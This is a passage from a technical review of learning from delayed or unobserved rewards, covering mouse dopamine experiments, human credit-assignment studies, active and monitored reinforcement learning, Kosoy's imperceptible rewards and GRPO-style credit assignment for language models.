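| 1 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −3.5 | +1 |
| 4 | −1.5 | +3 |
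| 6 | +0.5 | −4 |
| 8 | +2.5 | −2 |
| 10 | +4.5 | 0 |

A real mouse would be less certain, which would smooth the jump between 4 and 6 microlitres. On the first trial of a block, when neither learner knows the reward's size, the dopamine response should simply rise with it.

The response did rise steadily on the first trial, but not on the second. A model with belief states fitted the second-trial response, which a single-value model could not. The mice's licking also changed in the predicted direction. Between the second and third trials, they licked more if the reward was one of the smaller new sizes and less if it was one of the larger ones.

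A model that only tracks elapsed time cannot explain this result, because the timing was the same for every reward size. Expecting the last reward again cannot explain it either, because that would give no error on the second trial for any size. The mice seem to have treated each new reward as belonging to one of the two kinds of block they already knew. But the strength of the pattern varied between mice. Each mouse also had only about 42 trials with each new size, or roughly eight blocks, compared with almost 4,000 trials with each familiar size.

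### When a missing reward is a reason to switch

The mice in these conditioning tasks had no choices to make, but when an animal can choose, a missing reward may be a reason to try something else. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (Qü, Tai and colleagues, 2025), five mice chose between a left and a right port. One port gave water 75 per cent of the time and the other never did. After a mouse earned 7 to 23 rewards, the ports swapped roles without a signal.

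An unrewarded choice might therefore be bad luck or the first sign of a swap. A learner that is 95 per cent sure it has the right port should be 83 per cent sure after one unrewarded choice, 54 per cent after two and 23 per cent after three, ignoring the small chance of a swap in between. One reward proves that the port was right, because the other port never gives one. The mice took about two and a half trials to change ports after a swap.

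Qü and colleagues compared several models of the mice's choices using AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. Compared with a standard reinforcement learning model, a purely Bayesian model scored 537 points lower and a hybrid that learns values for beliefs scored 531 points lower. A third model, which has no beliefs but also adjusts the value of the unchosen port, scored 362 points lower. The two models with beliefs also better matched dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. The choice data could not distinguish between these two models, so it is unclear whether a mouse acts directly on its beliefs or learns values for them.

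*Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* reports a similar effect on dopamine in a two-port task. A learner that infers the state predicts the next reward at a port from past outcomes at both ports, whereas one that stores a separate value for each port uses only past outcomes at the port it is predicting.

#### Rewards as information

Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, tested whether the dopamine signals cause the next choice. Mice in a two-step task chose left or right. Each choice led to one of two further ports, up or down, on 80 per cent of trials and to the other on 20 per cent. Much of the time, one of these ports gave a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swapped from time to time.

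A reward at the upper port is evidence that the lower port is currently poor. After such a reward, the dopamine response was smaller if the next trial led to the lower port. A learner that valued the two ports independently would not show this effect, because a reward at the upper port would not change its value for the lower port.

The experimenters then activated or inhibited the dopamine neurons at the moment the mouse learned the outcome. Neither manipulation affected later choices, although real rewards affected them strongly. In their explanation, the mouse uses a reward to infer which port is currently good, and can act on that without changing any stored value. They reproduced the results with a neural network in which one part learned to predict observations, and so tracked the hidden state, while another learned values and actions from prediction errors.

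Dopamine can therefore behave like a prediction error while something else determines the next choice, a distinction that recordings alone tend to blur. Dopamine may still play a part in learning such a task, since these mice were already highly trained and the network needed its prediction errors to learn the task initially.

The mice also made little use of missing rewards. After an unrewarded trial, they were about equally likely to repeat their first choice whichever port it had led to, even though a missing reward was as informative as a reward. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the demands of foraging in nature. Their Bayesian model matched the mice's choices only when it treated missing rewards at the two ports as the same observation. This suggests that an animal can infer a hidden state while ignoring some of the evidence about it.

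### Looking back from the reward

Temporal-difference models learn to predict forwards, from a cue to the reward that may follow. In 2022, Jeong and colleagues proposed that animals instead learn backwards, by looking through their memory for possible causes when they receive a reward. They called their model ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), and argued that dopamine is better explained as a signal for learning these causes than as a temporal-difference error.

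The model learns from P(cue | reward), the probability that the cue came before a given reward, instead of P(reward | cue). Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) P(reward) / P(cue)

One attraction of ANCCR is that the animal doesn't have to pass value back through every moment of a delay, though it does have to remember the cue until the reward arrives. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* explains that an animal will miss causes that occurred long before the reward if it forgets too quickly, and will find false causes if it remembers for too long. In ANCCR, the length of memory therefore depends on how often events occur.

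#### Extra rewards, with and without a warning

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, report results that they consider incompatible with ANCCR. They trained 30 mice with an odour, A, which they presented on 40 per cent of trials and followed with water three-quarters of the time. Another 40 per cent of trials had no odour and no water. After five sessions, some mice also received water on three-quarters of these blank trials. Other mice received the same extra water, but after a new odour, C.

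At first, every reward came after odour A. With the extra rewards, only half did, so P(A | reward) fell from 1 to 0.5 while P(reward | A) stayed at 0.75. These probabilities are the same whether or not odour C announces the extra water, but the mice's behaviour differed. Mice that received unannounced water licked less and less after odour A, while those whose extra water was announced licked as much as before. The dopamine response to odour A fell sharply in the first group and by less in the second.

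Neither a simple backward count nor the usual forward measure of contingency can explain the difference between the groups. The forward measure, which is the probability of a reward with odour A minus the probability without it, dropped from 0.75 to 0.25 in both groups. Unlike these measures, ANCCR adjusts for competing causes, but Qian and colleagues find that its predictions also conflict with their data.

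Their explanation uses temporal-difference learning, in which the response to a cue depends on how much the cue raises the value. Unannounced water raises the value of the time between trials, because a reward could come at any moment, so odour A adds less to it. When odour C announces the water, a mouse that smells nothing can expect no water for at least the next few seconds. The value between trials is therefore lower, and odour A still raises it by a large amount.

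This explanation depends heavily on what the model treats as a state. A model that gives no value to the time between trials predicts no change in either group, while one that assumes the mouse can time the whole task perfectly predicts a fall in both. A critic could object that temporal-difference learning fits the data only because the modellers chose suitable states. The strongest answer comes from recurrent networks like the Value RNNs described earlier. The team trained these networks on temporal-difference errors without specifying the states, and the networks developed states much like those in the best hand-designed model.

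The researchers also tested ordinary omission by stopping all rewards for the group that had received unannounced water. Licking after odour A faded over three sessions and returned when the rewards resumed. The dopamine response fell and rose with the licking.

That agreement between licking and dopamine is weaker support for a learning theory if dopamine also affects licking directly. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* argues that it does, based on a reanalysis of recordings from several earlier conditioning studies. On that view, a larger burst of dopamine at the cue could make a mouse lick more on the same trial, regardless of what it has learned.

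### Rare rewards can teach more

The group behind ANCCR has since tested another of ANCCR's predictions. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), Dennis Burke, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues trained mice to associate a sound with sugar water and varied the time between trials. Some mice had a trial every 30 to 60 seconds and others every 5 to 10 minutes, according to Nautilus.

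The mice with longer gaps learned more from each reward, in proportion to the gap, so both groups needed the same total time to learn even though one had far fewer rewards. The dopamine measurements matched the behaviour. Namboodiri told PsyPost (*Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning*) that his model had predicted this, but he had expected the first experiments to prove the prediction wrong.

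For example, such a rule could give a learning rate of 0.01 to a mouse rewarded every 45 seconds and 0.1 to a mouse rewarded every seven and a half minutes. In one hour, the first mouse gets 80 rewards and the second gets 8. If each reward is 1 and both estimates start at 0, the first mouse's estimate reaches 0.55 and the second's reaches 0.57. With a learning rate of 0.01, the second would have reached only 0.08.

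Standard temporal-difference models don't predict this relationship because they treat the learning rate in such simple tasks as a free parameter. A modeller could still reproduce it by making the learning rate proportional to the time between rewards, without changing the prediction error. The finding therefore supports ANCCR and reveals a gap in the standard theory, but it doesn't settle what dopamine represents. It also concerns the time between rewards, not the delay between a cue and its reward.

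### How people credit a delayed reward

People can have the same trouble when other choices come between an action and its result. In *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially delayed rewards*, Maulhardt, Solway and Charpentier (2026) asked 142 participants to repeatedly choose between two of eight shapes. Four shapes gave their reward immediately and four gave it two trials later, and the reward amounts drifted during the task. The screen showed immediate and delayed rewards separately in one session and only their sum in the other.

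Suppose someone picks a shape that pays 1 immediately, and a payment of 4 arrives at the same time from a choice made two trials earlier. The screen shows either both amounts or only their total, 5. An eligibility trace that halves with each trial would give the choice in between twice as much credit as the choice that earned the 4. The alternative model, which the paper calls tabular, updates only the two choices that could have produced the payments.

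In the first session, people who saw separate amounts picked the better shape on 71 per cent of trials, compared with 61 per cent for those who saw sums. After the groups swapped conditions, people picked the better shape on 64 per cent of trials with separate amounts and 65 per cent with sums. The group that began with separate amounts did better overall, so seeing the structure clearly at first may have helped them later.

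The researchers also tested whether people repeated a delayed choice when the shape came up again three trials later. When people saw separate amounts, they were 21 to 30 percentage points more likely to repeat the choice after a positive delayed reward than after a negative one. The tabular model predicted a difference of 20 to 28 points, and the eligibility trace model predicted only 8 to 16. When people saw sums, the two models were harder to distinguish. Maulhardt and colleagues conclude that people use a mixture of both methods and rely more on the tabular one when the feedback is clear.

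Because the tabular model has the two-trial delay built in, it can describe how people use their knowledge of a delay but not how they discover it. In *A State-Transition-Free Delayed-Feedback Task Elicits Heterogeneous Human Responses*, Hirata, Sato and colleagues (2025) left 40 participants to discover a delay for themselves. The participants saw three pairs of shapes in an unpredictable order. Choosing A over B earned a point immediately, while choosing C over D earned a point that appeared only on a later trial with E and F, where the choice made no difference.

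The researchers expected people to learn this, based on models with eligibility traces. But participants chose C 49.5 per cent of the time overall, no better than chance. Some came to prefer D, and some may have developed a superstitious preference for E or F, the shapes on the screen when the delayed point appeared. In an earlier version of the task, two of five chimpanzees had learned to choose the shape with the delayed reward, but that reward sometimes seemed immediate because it could arrive just as the animal chose the same shape again.

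Nine of the 40 people learned to choose C. When Hirata and colleagues asked these nine afterwards to describe the task, only one gave the correct rule. The other eight had learned to earn the delayed reward while misunderstanding how the task worked.

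## What can be learned when a reward is earned but not shown?

The people in these experiments eventually saw every point they earned. A learner with unobserved rewards may never see them by waiting, but it can sometimes find out what they were, for example by paying for a test, switching on a sensor or asking a person.

### Paying to see a reward

In the simplest version, described by Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, the learner decides at each step whether to see the reward for its current action at a fixed query cost, c. It earns the reward either way, and it tries to maximise its total reward minus its query costs. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give the example of a medical trial in which the treatments are cheap but each evaluation by a doctor costs £5,000. After 200 patients, two treatments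 look almost equally good, and someone must decide whether another evaluation is worth the money.

Whether it is worth paying to see a reward depends partly on how many later decisions can use the result. Suppose a clinic has 20 patients left to treat and knows that the standard treatment earns 0.5 per patient. A new treatment earns either 1 for every patient, with probability 0.4, or 0 for every patient. If the clinic keeps to the standard treatment, it earns 10. If it gives the new treatment to the first patient and pays to see the result, it expects 0.4 from that patient and 0.7 from each of the other 19, because it can then use whichever treatment is better. The expected total is 13.7 minus the query's cost, c, so the query is worth paying for if c is less than 3.7. With only two patients left, that limit falls to 0.1.

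Schulze and Evans describe three standard ways of exploring that would never choose to query the reward. An optimistic learner assumes that the new treatment earns 1 and gives it to all 20 patients without checking. On average it earns 8, which is less than if it had never tried the new treatment. Thompson sampling picks one possible world at random, according to its probability, and acts as if that world were real, so a query would tell it nothing new. A temporal-difference learner that occasionally acts at random will query by accident, but it then learns that every action is worth c less with a query than without one, so it stops querying.

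A learner that queries its rewards also has to decide when to stop. Krueger and colleagues explain that the best plan in a bandit problem is to query for some number of rounds and then never again. A round without a query leaves the learner with the same information and less time to use it, so a query that wasn't worth its cost before is worth even less now. Finding the exact stopping point is usually impractical. For example, with two actions, rewards of 0 or 1 and 1,000 rounds, the calculation takes on the order of a trillion steps.

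A learner that judges each query on its own stops querying too early, because one noisy result rarely changes which action looks best. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate how many queries in a row it would take to make a different action look best. The learner keeps querying while those queries would cost less in total than a set multiple of the reward it expects to lose by committing now. In simulations with 10,000 rounds and query costs of 2 and 50, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it handled the change in cost better.

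A rough calculation shows how much a query cost slows learning. To tell apart two actions whose average rewards differ by Δ, a learner needs about 1/Δ² observations. In an ordinary bandit, each try of the worse action loses only Δ, so the total loss from finding the better action is about 1/Δ. Never finding it loses about nΔ over n rounds. The worst case is when these two losses are equal, at Δ = 1/√n, which gives a regret of about √n. When each observation has a query cost of c, the total query cost of finding the better action is about c/Δ². The worst case is then Δ = (c/n)^(1/3), with a regret of about c^(1/3) n^(2/3). For a million rounds and c = 1, the regret is about 10,000 instead of 1,000. Krueger and colleagues report the same worst-case exponents, 1/2 and 2/3, for the two problems.

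In a task with many states, the learner can skip queries about rewards it can't avoid. For example, every game of chess starts from the same position, so a reward for reaching that position couldn't affect any choice. If a long path has a single fork at the end, the learner should query only at the fork, but if the fork comes at the start, every reward after it matters. Krueger and colleagues found that methods that estimate the value of each query separately did well on a map with a long unavoidable stretch but queried too much on a plain ten-step chain. When each query on that chain carried a large penalty, never querying did remarkably well.

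Schulze and Evans treat the learner's beliefs as part of the state and search through simulated futures, including ones where the learner has given up some reward to query for information. An existing search method of this kind queried far too little. A query helps in a simulation only if later choices use the answer, and the choices in that method's quick playouts did not use it. Schulze and Evans's version, BAMCP++, lets the simulated learner keep learning during the playout. It was close to optimal on small problems and beat a Q-learner with special querying rules on larger ones, although they also found obstacles to scaling it up.

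### Adding a monitor to the problem

A fixed penalty for seeing the reward doesn't describe a household robot whose owner is sometimes out, or a sensor whose battery can run down. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism: Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, use the monitored Markov decision process (Mon-MDP), which links an ordinary MDP, the environment, to a monitor with its own states, actions and rewards. The monitor controls what the learner sees of the environment's reward. A monitor state might be a measuring device's remaining charge, a monitor action might be switching the device on, and a negative monitor reward might be the penalty for running it.

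At each step, the learner chooses one action for the environment and one for the monitor. The environment produces a reward rᴱ and the monitor a reward rᴹ. The learner always sees rᴹ. In place of rᴱ it receives a signal that is either the true rᴱ or the symbol ⊥, meaning "not observable". Its aim is to maximise the expected value of

(r₀ᴱ + r₀ᴹ) + γ(r₁ᴱ + r₁ᴹ) + γ²(r₂ᴱ + r₂ᴹ) + …

which includes every rᴱ that it never saw. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which the monitor's only action is to ask, at a fixed price.

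The environment's reward doesn't depend on the monitor, so whatever the learner sees with the monitor on also holds with the monitor off. The learner can therefore average the rewards it has seen for each environment state and action, and use that average whenever it receives ⊥. A version of Q-learning that does this converges on an optimal policy if the learner never stops exploring and three conditions hold:

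- From any combination of state and action, counting the environment and monitor together, the learner can reach any other.
- For every environment reward, there is some situation in which the learner has a chance of seeing it.
- The monitor is truthful, so it either shows the true reward or shows ⊥.

The third condition fails when a human evaluator can't see the outcome of the work, because the score may then be wrong rather than missing.

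### Why optimism takes the small coin for ever

These conditions guarantee success only if the learner explores enough, and the corridor with two coins shows how an optimistic learner can fail to. In this version, which uses invented numbers, the corridor has six cells and the learner starts in the second. A coin worth 0.1 lies one step to the left and a coin worth 1 lies four steps to the right. Taking either coin ends the episode. At the start, the learner can press a button that makes the coins' rewards visible for that episode. Pressing it takes one step and reduces the learner's reward by 0.2. The discount factor is 0.9, and the learner initially assumes that both coins are worth 1.

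| Plan | Return the learner expects | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Go right | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Press the button, then go left | 0.70 | −0.11 |
| Press the button, then go right | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The learner goes left because that plan has the highest estimate. If it could see the reward, it would learn that the coin is worth only 0.1 and go right next time. But without the button it receives ⊥, which gives it no reason to change the estimate, so it goes left again in every later episode. Each time it earns 0.63 less than it could have. Pressing the button once and then going left would have lowered its reward in that episode by another 0.21, which it would have recovered in the next.

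Replacing the unseen reward with a reward model's estimate doesn't solve this, because the model can't improve without observing rewards. More frequent feedback doesn't necessarily help either. Parisi and colleagues consider a corridor where every empty cell gives a visible penalty that grows with its distance from the large coin. Moving toward the large coin therefore reduces the penalty at each step, but the optimistic learner still takes the small coin because that ends the penalties sooner.

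### Visiting the least-tried choices on purpose

Parisi and colleagues' remedy is to choose where to explore without considering reward. The learner counts how often it has tried each action in each joint state of the environment and monitor. At every step t, it finds the state-action pair with the lowest count, N, and computes log(t)/N. If the ratio is above a fixed threshold, the learner heads for that pair. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value.

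With a threshold of 1, for example, the learner explores at step 1,000 if it has tried any combination fewer than seven times, since the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9. At step 1,000,000, the requirement has risen only to 14. The learner keeps returning to every combination, but Parisi and colleagues prove that the share of time it spends exploring falls to zero, as long as the expected time to reach any combination has an upper limit. In the corridor, the combinations include pressing the button and taking each coin with the monitor on, so the learner has to see what both coins are worth.

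It also has to learn how to reach its target. For each combination, it learns a separate set of values from an artificial reward that is 1 when that combination occurs and 0 otherwise. These values, which the paper calls successor functions, estimate how often and how soon the learner will reach the combination. The learner always receives the artificial reward, so ordinary temporal-difference learning works even if the monitor hides every other reward. The drawback is that a task with 1,000 combinations needs 1,000 sets of 1,000 values.

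Parisi and colleagues tested the method on small grid worlds with a coin worth 1, distracting coins worth 0.1 and, in some cases, hazards. They ran each world with fully visible rewards and with each of five monitors. One monitor hid half of all non-zero rewards at random. With the other four, the learner had to ask to see the reward, press a button, find whichever expert was available, or take several monitor actions in the right order, with a penalty of 0.2 each time.

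The experiments compared the new method with five others over 100 runs. With fully visible rewards and no randomness, pure optimism was best, as theory predicts. With hidden rewards, only the new method found the best policy in the great majority of runs for every world and monitor. Hiding half the rewards at random, with no penalty to the learner, still made the optimistic learner settle on worse policies. These results are good evidence for separating exploration from reward estimates, although all the tasks were small enough for the learner to count every combination.

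### Assuming the worst about rewards that nobody can see

Suppose a learner can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to a place whose reward it can never observe. The place on the left might hold a treasure chest or another snake. The learner can't find out which, however much it explores, and the second of the three conditions fails. In research on Mon-MDPs, such a problem is called unsolvable.

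*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* replaces the goal of finding the best policy with the reachable goal of finding the minimax-optimal policy. This is the best policy for the version of the task that is consistent with everything the learner could ever observe and gives each permanently hidden reward its lowest possible value. In the example, the learner goes up to the gold bars, even if the treasure is on the left.

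The learner has difficulty telling a reward it can never see from one it hasn't seen yet. The method builds on an optimistic algorithm, which adds a bonus to each estimate and shrinks it as observations accumulate. The bonus for a permanently hidden reward would never shrink, so the learner would keep seeking that reward forever. The method therefore gives every reward it hasn't yet observed the lowest possible value. But this makes the learner avoid places where a little persistence would have revealed a good reward.

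It solves this by setting aside some episodes for observation. In these, the learner earns an artificial reward for trying combinations whose environment reward it has never seen. The artificial reward is based on an upper limit for the probability that one more try would reveal something. After n tries without success, that limit is

1 − exp(−β/n)

where β sets how cautious the learner is about giving up. With β = 3, it is 0.95 after one failure, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred. In practice, the number of observation episodes grows with the logarithm of the total, so the learner spends nearly all its later episodes earning reward.

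The paper proves that, with high probability, the learner's policy is close to minimax-optimal on all but a limited number of steps. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward, so halving this probability doubles the limit. The paper argues that no method can improve much on this dependence on ρ. The limit also contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵, so raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies that factor by 100,000. The limit shows how the difficulty scales but is not useful for forecasting training time.

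In one test, the short route to a treasure chest passed through cells with a hidden reward of −10. The new method learned to go round them, even when the monitor revealed the other rewards only 5 per cent of the time. The least-tried method of Parisi and colleagues kept walking through them. The test favours pessimism because −10 was the lowest reward in the task, so the pessimistic assumption about the hidden cells was exactly right. According to the paper, the older method would eventually learn the same policy if its reward estimates started pessimistic. On 48 benchmarks from the earlier paper, the new method did better on 43 and about as well on the other five, with settings tuned by hand for each environment.

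### Guessing hidden rewards from similar situations

Assuming that every unseen reward is the worst possible can be very wasteful. In one version of the plant-watering task, Mohammedalamen and Bowling let the learner see rewards only in the left half of a room. The lowest reward in the task is −1, for watering a plant that is already wet. A learner that assumed every action in the right half earned −1 would stay out of it and let half the plants dry up.

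One neural network learned to predict the reward from the environment's state and action, using only steps where the learner had seen the reward. A second network learned action values from these predictions. The learner watered plants on both sides of the room and earned nearly as much on the right as on the left. Formally, this task is unsolvable, because nothing the learner sees rules out a penalty for watering plants on the right. The learner succeeded because the first network treated similar plants alike, which happened to be correct in this room.

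In the earlier version, where the learner could query each reward for a penalty of 0.2, the learner with the reward model soon stopped querying but still watered the plants. The learner that recorded hidden rewards as 0 kept querying at every step. In its records, watering a dry plant appeared to earn 0.8 with a query and nothing without one. The learner that skipped steps with hidden rewards kept querying whenever it watered a plant.

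Then Mohammedalamen and Bowling added cacti to the unmonitored half, with a penalty of 1 for watering one. The cacti looked different from the other plants, but the learner watered them about as often. It never saw the penalty, so more training on the same data could not correct the mistake.

To make the learner more careful, they trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The learner repeatedly draws ten of these models and improves its policy using either the average of their five lowest predictions or the single lowest one. Suppose seven of the ten predict +1 for watering an unfamiliar plant and three predict −1. The average of all ten is 0.4, which favours watering, but the five lowest average −0.2 and the single lowest is −1.

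They tested this in a garden with cacti in both halves and some unfamiliar plants in the unmonitored half. With a single reward model, the learner watered one unfamiliar type about four times per episode, more often than it watered the familiar plants in the monitored half. Both cautious versions watered that type about a fifth as often, and watered familiar plants 16 to 30 per cent more often. This kind of caution depends on differences between the models' predictions. In this garden, the learner had already seen penalties for watering cacti, so the models could produce different predictions for new plants. If all 500 models had learned from a room where watering any plant was good, they might all have been wrong about cacti in the same way.

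### Letting other signals stand in for the reward

A hidden reward may also leave traces. A film service might want to know whether viewers liked a film. Only one in ten leaves a rating, but the service's records show who watched to the end. Ratings are even scarcer when the service uses old records to judge a new policy for recommending films, which researchers call off-policy learning. If the old policy showed a film to one viewer in ten and the new one would show it to everybody, each viewer who was shown the film has to stand for ten, and because only one in ten of them left a rating, each rating has to stand for a hundred.

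Using the other signal, whether viewers finish the film, reduces the noise. Suppose that, for past films, 80 per cent of viewers who finished liked the film, as did 20 per cent of those who gave up. The service shows film A to 1,000 people and two-thirds of them finish it. The predicted share who liked it is 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. If those percentages also hold for film A, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.009, compared with 0.049 for an average of the 100 ratings.

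These predictions can be biased. Film B keeps viewers watching with a mystery and then disappoints them, so 80 per cent finish it but only half like it. The rule predicts 0.68 and wrongly places B above A. Data from more viewers would only increase the service's confidence in the wrong ranking, and a policy trained on these predictions would select more films like B.

The service can use the ratings to correct the predictions:

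estimate = average prediction for all viewers + average of (rating − prediction) for those who rated

For film B, the correction is 0.50 − 0.68 = −0.18, which brings the estimate back to 0.50. If some kinds of viewers rate more often than others, the service has to weight each rater by one over the probability that such a viewer leaves a rating. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the prediction rule is poor, but it loses most of the gain in precision. For film A, its standard error is 0.041, only slightly smaller than with ratings alone. The correction also fails if liking a film itself makes people more likely to rate it, because the prediction errors for raters then no longer represent those for all viewers.

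### Rewards that an experiment could reveal

All of these methods assume that hidden rewards are tied to something the learner can observe or reason about. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, asks when this is enough to make learning possible. In one of her examples, Alice, who lives in Dominica, donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa. Alice cares about the result but will probably never see it.

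Kosoy first shows that there are problems no learner can solve. In one, the learner starts in a state worth 1/2 and can then move between a good state worth 1 and a bad state worth 0. It has two actions, plus and minus. Under one hypothesis, plus always leads to the good state and minus to the bad one, and under the other, the effects are reversed. The learner receives the same observation whatever happens, so it can never find out which hypothesis is true. If both are equally likely, every policy has an expected reward of 1/2 per step, while an agent that knew the true hypothesis would get 1 on every step after the first. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected returns are 5 and 9.5. The learner can't close this gap even though no action does permanent damage and it knows what each state is worth.

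Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value given what the learner has observed hides the failure without fixing it, although the expected return of every policy stays the same. Every step in the example is now worth 1/2, even for someone who knows the truth, so the learner's regret is zero.

Kosoy instead restricts what a reward can depend on. She defines an instrumental state by the probability of every future observation for every way the learner might act. The good and bad states in the example have identical probabilities, so they are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. The reward must also be consistent with mixtures. For example, if a state is indistinguishable from a coin toss between two others, its reward must be the average of theirs.

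Her first theorem is that for every reward that varies continuously with the instrumental state and respects mixtures, there is an experiment that is certain to end and whose result equals the reward on average, though a single result can be far off. The estimate applies to the state at the start of the experiment, which matters because the experiment may destroy what it measures. In another of Kosoy's examples, an agent makes paperclips inside a box with a shutter. Opening the shutter shows what the agent has made but also sends the machinery out of control and ruins it, so the agent has to keep the shutter closed most of the time.

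The second theorem gives a regret bound for a learner that sees the state but doesn't know the state's reward. Kosoy gives the example of a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can tell the metals apart by sight but has to weigh some balls to learn which metal is heavier. In the proof, the learner draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a random length of time, runs the experiment and then draws again. This is Thompson sampling with experiments added at intervals, because Thompson sampling alone doesn't choose actions to gain information.

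As γ approaches 1 and the learner looks further ahead, the bound on the average reward lost per step shrinks roughly with the cube root of 1 − γ, apart from a logarithmic factor. Looking a thousand times further ahead cuts the bound to about a tenth. With visible rewards, the corresponding bound shrinks with the square root and would fall to about a thirty-second. Longer experiments and a more complicated set of possible reward functions raise the bound. Over n steps, a cube-root rate means a total loss of about n^(2/3), the same exponent that Krueger and colleagues give for bandits with query costs. Kosoy describes their problem as a special case of hers, which suggests that the rate can't improve much in general.

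The theorem applies only when the learner already has a suitable experiment, can see the state, and can't make a permanent mistake. Kosoy left the case of hidden states for later work. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* also discusses learners that can be destroyed. A bodyguard robot destroyed while blocking a bullet can't run an experiment afterwards to find out whether the person it was protecting survived. If it receives the same blank observation forever after its destruction, the outcomes in which the person lives and dies are the same instrumental state, so the reward can't depend on which one occurred. Kosoy suggests that an outside adviser could vouch for such outcomes, and considers it plausible but unproven that a regret bound would still hold.

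It is also unclear how a designer would write down such a reward. People usually describe what they want in terms of a particular model of the world, such as "the heavier balls go in this bin", but an instrumental reward has to cover every environment the learner might be in, including ones the designer never considered. Kosoy proposes extending the original description in the simplest way, measured by the length of the shortest program that specifies both the experiment and how to score it. She leaves the details to future research.

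## How is one final score spread over a language model's long run?

A language model in training usually sees its reward, but often gets only one number for a whole run. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token is an action, and the text so far is the state. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models and puts the length of a solution to a hard competition problem at 10,000 to 30,000 tokens or more. An agent that repairs software may use 500,000 tokens over more than a hundred turns, each consisting of a message or tool call and the environment's response. At the end of the run, a checker typically gives 1 for a correct answer or a working repair and 0 for anything else.

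### The same credit for every token

The usual method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model attempts the same task G times, and each rollout's advantage depends on how its score compares with the group's:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes every token in a rollout more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The group average replaces a value network, a second network that estimates values and is typically as large as the model itself, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

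In GRPO, each rollout's score is part of the average it has to beat. The leave-one-out method, which *Back to Basics* (2024) applies to language models, compares each rollout only with the others:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other scores) / (G − 1)

Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed. GRPO gives each success an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Leave-one-out gives each success 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 and each failure 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. Leaving a rollout out of its own average removes a bias, but the effect is small. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows that, for a group of G rollouts, this is the same as subtracting the full average and multiplying by G/(G − 1), which is 8/7 here. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because it gives extra weight to uneven groups. It doubles the advantages in an evenly split group of eight but triples them in a group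 with a single success.

Both methods give every token in a rollout the same advantage. Jang (2026) explains in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* that treating each token as a separate action would not change this. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so with a single reward at the end, the basic policy gradient is the same whether the action is the whole answer or each token.

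In a successful software repair, the turn that found the bug gets the same credit as a turn that reformatted a file. As with the even spreading of returns described earlier, useful turns can still get more credit on average over many runs. But the signal is noisy, and Jang writes that in the worst case its variance grows with the square of the answer's length. Zhang cites a study in which agents trained this way began repeating the same safe actions.

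### When every rollout gets the same score

If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, each score equals the average, so every advantage is 0. The model then learns nothing from the task, even if some of the failed attempts came much closer to succeeding than others.

If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all G rollouts in a group succeed or all fail is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. The table shows this chance for groups of eight, and the average number of rollouts needed to get a group with mixed scores. The last column is for a sampler that adds rollouts one at a time until it has at least one success and one failure.

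| Chance of success, p | Groups of eight with equal scores | Rollouts per mixed group of eight | Rollouts until one success and one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 8.1 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 17% | 9.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 24 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 92% | 104 | 100 |

*DAPO* (2025) responds by resampling. It draws more tasks than it needs, drops those whose rollouts all succeeded or all failed, and continues until the batch is full. Training then reached the same performance faster. But *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), which derives the formula for the last column, 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, warns that such comparisons count training updates but not discarded rollouts. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) needed three to nine times as many rollouts per batch with resampling.

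The requirements in the table are lowest when the model succeeds about half the time, which is a reason to choose tasks of middling difficulty. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* takes one rollout per task and gives less priority to tasks that the model almost always passes or almost always fails.

With both approaches, the model may get little practice on the tasks it most needs to learn. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes this objection to DAPO and gives harder tasks more rollouts instead. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples answers in stages and stops once one is correct. If none is, it replaces one failure with an old correct answer to the same task. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes another option, comparing each score with a fixed number instead of the group average, so that a group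 of failures still changes the model.

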